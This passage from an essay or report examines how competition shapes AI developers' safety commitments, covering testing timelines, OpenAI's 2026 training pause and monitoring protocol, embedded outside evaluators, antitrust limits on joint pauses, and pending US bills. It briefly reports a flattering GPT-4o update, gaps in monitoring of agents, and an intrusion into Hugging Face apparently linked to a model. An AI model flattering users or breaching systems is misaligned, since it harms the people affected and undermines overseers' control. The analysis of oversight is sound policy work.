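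Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers consider the change a broken commitment, and that some now give no weight to any developer's safety promises. The new policy removes the firmest limit on Anthropic's conduct, though it makes that conduct easier to examine by requiring regular public reports on risk and outside review of some of them.

Other companies' rules have also depended on rivals. In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from the same month, based its limits on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival has already released a model with the same dangerous ability, Meta's model may no longer meet that test, so the limit can loosen without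 any change to the text. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, xAI (now SpaceXAI) set numerical targets for its own models, which do not change when a rival releases a worse model. However, one of these targets, lying less than half the time on a test of honesty, was very easy to meet.

### Shorter tests and disputed cuts

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some employees and outside testers only days to examine new models, down from months in the past. People involved blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and was confident in its methods.

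Both accounts could be true. Software can run thousands of test conversations quickly, but it does not help specialists notice unfamiliar problems faster. Later that month, specialists sensed a problem that OpenAI's automated tests had missed in the flattering GPT-4o update.

That April, OpenAI also stopped requiring tests of whether a model could spread disinformation (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI explained in its framework that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and that other company rules already prohibited political manipulation. This may be a sincere judgement about which risks matter most, but the change also saved time before each launch, and the public record does not show which reason mattered more.

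In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Several senior safety staff had also left the company, including its head of safety systems. Departures are weak evidence, since people leave for many reasons. All of these reports concern OpenAI, which journalists watch more closely than most of its competitors, so they don't show whether other developers test for longer.

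### Scores for keeping promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the US government in 2023. The researchers turned the promises into a detailed checklist and searched public documents for evidence that each company had kept them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The average score for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

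This method measures what companies disclose. A company that guards its model weights well but publishes nothing about it scores zero. Companies also have more reason to keep quiet about security than about any other promise, so their scores on it are probably too low.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for caution about AI, asks a panel of experts to grade developers on their policies and conduct. In the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade among eight companies, a C+. Several others got a D. The panel has to rely heavily on published material, and the grades depend on what the experts consider adequate.

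All of these developers face strong competition, yet some publish and do much more than others, so competition does not force every company down to the same level. However, the best scorers were also among the market leaders and may have had more resources for safeguards. Tracking the same companies for several years would be a stronger test, because it would show whether their scores fell when their lead shrank.

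### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed development while its closest rival did not, contrary to what the simplest race model predicts. OpenAI had found early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "critical" level for hacking ability in the company's framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. The largest planned training run remained on hold after the pause.

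OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If a monitor finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The company admits that its new security standards were very costly and delayed its research.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety, and that its framework had committed it to do so at the critical level. This suggests a voluntary promise can influence a company even when keeping it is expensive. But the Hugging Face intrusion a month earlier had brought OpenAI legal trouble and bad publicity, so it had other reasons to be careful. The company said the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that incident alone.

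Four days earlier, Anthropic had argued in a 186-page report that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that the two companies could end up on different release schedules while both prepare to go public. Outsiders cannot tell which company judged its own models correctly. Anthropic may have had better safeguards or been less willing to lose time.

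Nick Moës of The Future Society, a nonprofit, argued that OpenAI risked being "replaced by Anthropic" if it kept slowing down alone, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. This did not happen in the following months; by mid-November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and was still among the leading developers. But a company that can withstand a two-week pause may still refuse to stop for a year, since its customers would have much more time to leave.

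Many people in the industry would prefer a slowdown that includes everyone. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow development if that becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI's chief scientist has called for both a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

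### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators with good access could help show each company that its rivals are being careful too. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic compared the six to the examiners who work inside large American banks. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

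| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who has access | Six METR employees; other evaluators get less | Four organisations, each within an agreed scope |
| Publication | METR can publish without Anthropic's approval | Each organisation publishes independently |
| The company's powers | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

These arrangements go well beyond what the companies had to do, and both came during intense competition. They are also more useful than a company's own report, because METR has already published unwelcome findings, including the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. However, OpenAI's power to ask for delays could matter a great deal, because a warning about a fault in a widely used model is much less useful to other developers and deployers if it appears two months after the fault was found.

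METR now works inside both companies, so it can notice a weakness they share. But if both rely on METR's judgement, a blind spot in its methods could leave the same fault undetected at each. OpenAI's use of four evaluators reduces this risk if more than one of them examines the same problem. Both arrangements are voluntary, so the companies could narrow them later, perhaps when a rival's launch makes outside scrutiny harder to accommodate.

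### Agreements between rivals

Developers could agree to test every model for a minimum period or to pause together, but such an agreement may be illegal. Courts applying the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. But when competitors agree to limit output, courts normally condemn the agreement without considering the justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a joint pause could look like an agreement to limit output.

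The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. If each developer decides for itself to pause under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk, but also no assurance that the others will stop. A formal pact gives more assurance and carries the most risk. Under an intermediate design, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which tests the models and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend than a pact, though one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. Felstead points out that the features that make a pause credible, such as verification and penalties for cheating, would also help to prove an unlawful agreement.

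Arguing that the pause makes people safer may not help. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the US Supreme Court rejected that defense in 1978. The court might be more sympathetic to an argument about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company's lawyers would have to consider the possibility of years of litigation and triple damages.

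Fear of breaking antitrust law already limits even modest cooperation between AI developers. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes the director of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body through which developers share warnings. He testified that its members had been cautious about even discussing how to detect distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a competitor's model. They had not discussed how to counter it. US agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024 and began asking for comments on new ones in February 2026. New guidelines would help, but they would not stop private companies or state governments from suing.

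The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026, would protect developers that share information or coordinate delays to reduce certain serious risks. These include help with making weapons, serious threats to critical infrastructure, and a large loss of the ability to oversee or switch off AI. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to reduce these risks, and it would have to notify the Justice Department before coordinating a delay. People who contributed to the bill wrote the Just Security article supporting it, but the bill's safeguards against abuse look reasonable.

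An agreement to hold back models that can design biological weapons would probably qualify for legal protection. An agreement to release ordinary updates over two weeks instead of two days would prevent many shared failures, but it might not qualify unless the companies could show that a faulty update would seriously threaten critical infrastructure. Even with legal protection, companies would still be tempted to release quickly for commercial reasons. Just Security acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. A company that does not want to slow down can also use competition law as an excuse.

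A common standard written by an independent body would raise fewer legal problems, because each developer could decide independently to follow it. Hospitals and banks could then require it in their contracts, which would reward developers that comply. It would work less well for developers that sell mainly to consumers, because few consumers would read the standard.

### What laws have changed, and what Congress may add

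If a law applies to every developer, companies don't have to worry that rivals will ignore the rule. It also removes most of the competition-law problem, since companies that obey a statute are not colluding. Some early evidence suggests that laws change what companies put in writing. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its voluntary framework, to meet its obligations under California's law and the EU's code of practice. It commits the company to withholding a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless further safeguards reduce them enough. Unlike the voluntary framework, it makes no exception for cases where a rival has weaker safeguards. But OpenAI still decides what is acceptable, and the new document does not prove that the company's conduct has changed.

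Three major AI proposals were before Congress in early December 2026, and none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Monitoring | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Government-backed evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | The government could block a dangerous model |
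| MONITOR Act | Government-backed evaluations | A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | The government could block a dangerous model and limit how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Hugging Face, for example, might be able to claim compensation for an intrusion like the one in July. How strongly this would discourage rushed releases depends on how much courts could award. Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028.

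The FRONTIER Act grew out of a discussion draft. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful overall because it would override so many state laws. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) announced a narrower version in July. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, that version would still have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models. By December, none of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. This protects states such as California, though developers may have to follow several sets of rules.

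Requiring approval before release is the most direct remedy for racing, because no developer can gain by skipping the check, but it depends on the regulator having enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a blueprint for pre-release review, warns that such a requirement works only if the agency can keep pace with every frontier release. If the agency can complete two reviews a month and five developers each submit one model a month, 18 models will be waiting after six months. The agency would then have to delay useful models for a long time or examine each one less thoroughly.

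All three proposals focus on dangerous models, so they would probably do little about ordinary shared faults, such as repeated lending errors or failed updates. Congress could address these faults by requiring staged releases for updates that reach very large numbers of users, whatever the model's capabilities.

### Objections to binding rules

One objection is that regulation favours large companies. An audit that costs $5 million a year would take 10% of revenue from a developer that earns $50 million, but only 0.05% from one that earns $10 billion. Another objection, from the technology industry group NetChoice, is that the audits in the discussion draft could expose trade secrets (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). The draft would have exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).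 This kind of exemption removes most of the burden from small companies, but it also exempts a small developer whose model is deeply embedded in hospitals, so the threshold should depend on the number and type of deployers as well as revenue.

A rule that drives developers out of the market would also make deployers more dependent on those that remain. If five developers each have 20% of the market and one leaves, with its users split evenly among the others, a fault at one developer would affect 25% of users instead of 20%. If harm grows with the square of the share of users affected, because a larger failure leaves fewer alternatives, the rule would have to lower each developer's chance of a fault by more than 20% to reduce expected harm. Good release rules could plausibly do that, but a rule that mostly adds paperwork could not.

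Foreign developers are harder to regulate. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would cover any company operating in "interstate or foreign commerce" that trains a model above a certain size, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). This could include a Chinese developer that sells in the United States, but the US government would struggle to enforce the rule against a foreign company that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download. Just Security cites an estimate by AISI, the British government's testing institute, that models with downloadable weights were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability in mid-2026. American developers could therefore lose their lead if a rule held them back for a year, but not if it delayed them by a few weeks.

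The loss from delaying a public release also depends on how foreign developers catch up. If they rely heavily on distilling American models, the delay also holds back their copies. But access to any one comparable model may be enough to copy its abilities, so this works only if all the leading American developers wait. A common rule is therefore more useful here than a promise by a single company.

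The risk of shared failures depends less on where a developer is based than on who uses its models. If many American hospitals use the same foreign model, a fault in it could disrupt all of them. Even if a health regulator has no power over the developer, it can set conditions for the hospitals, such as keeping a tested backup and introducing each new version in stages.
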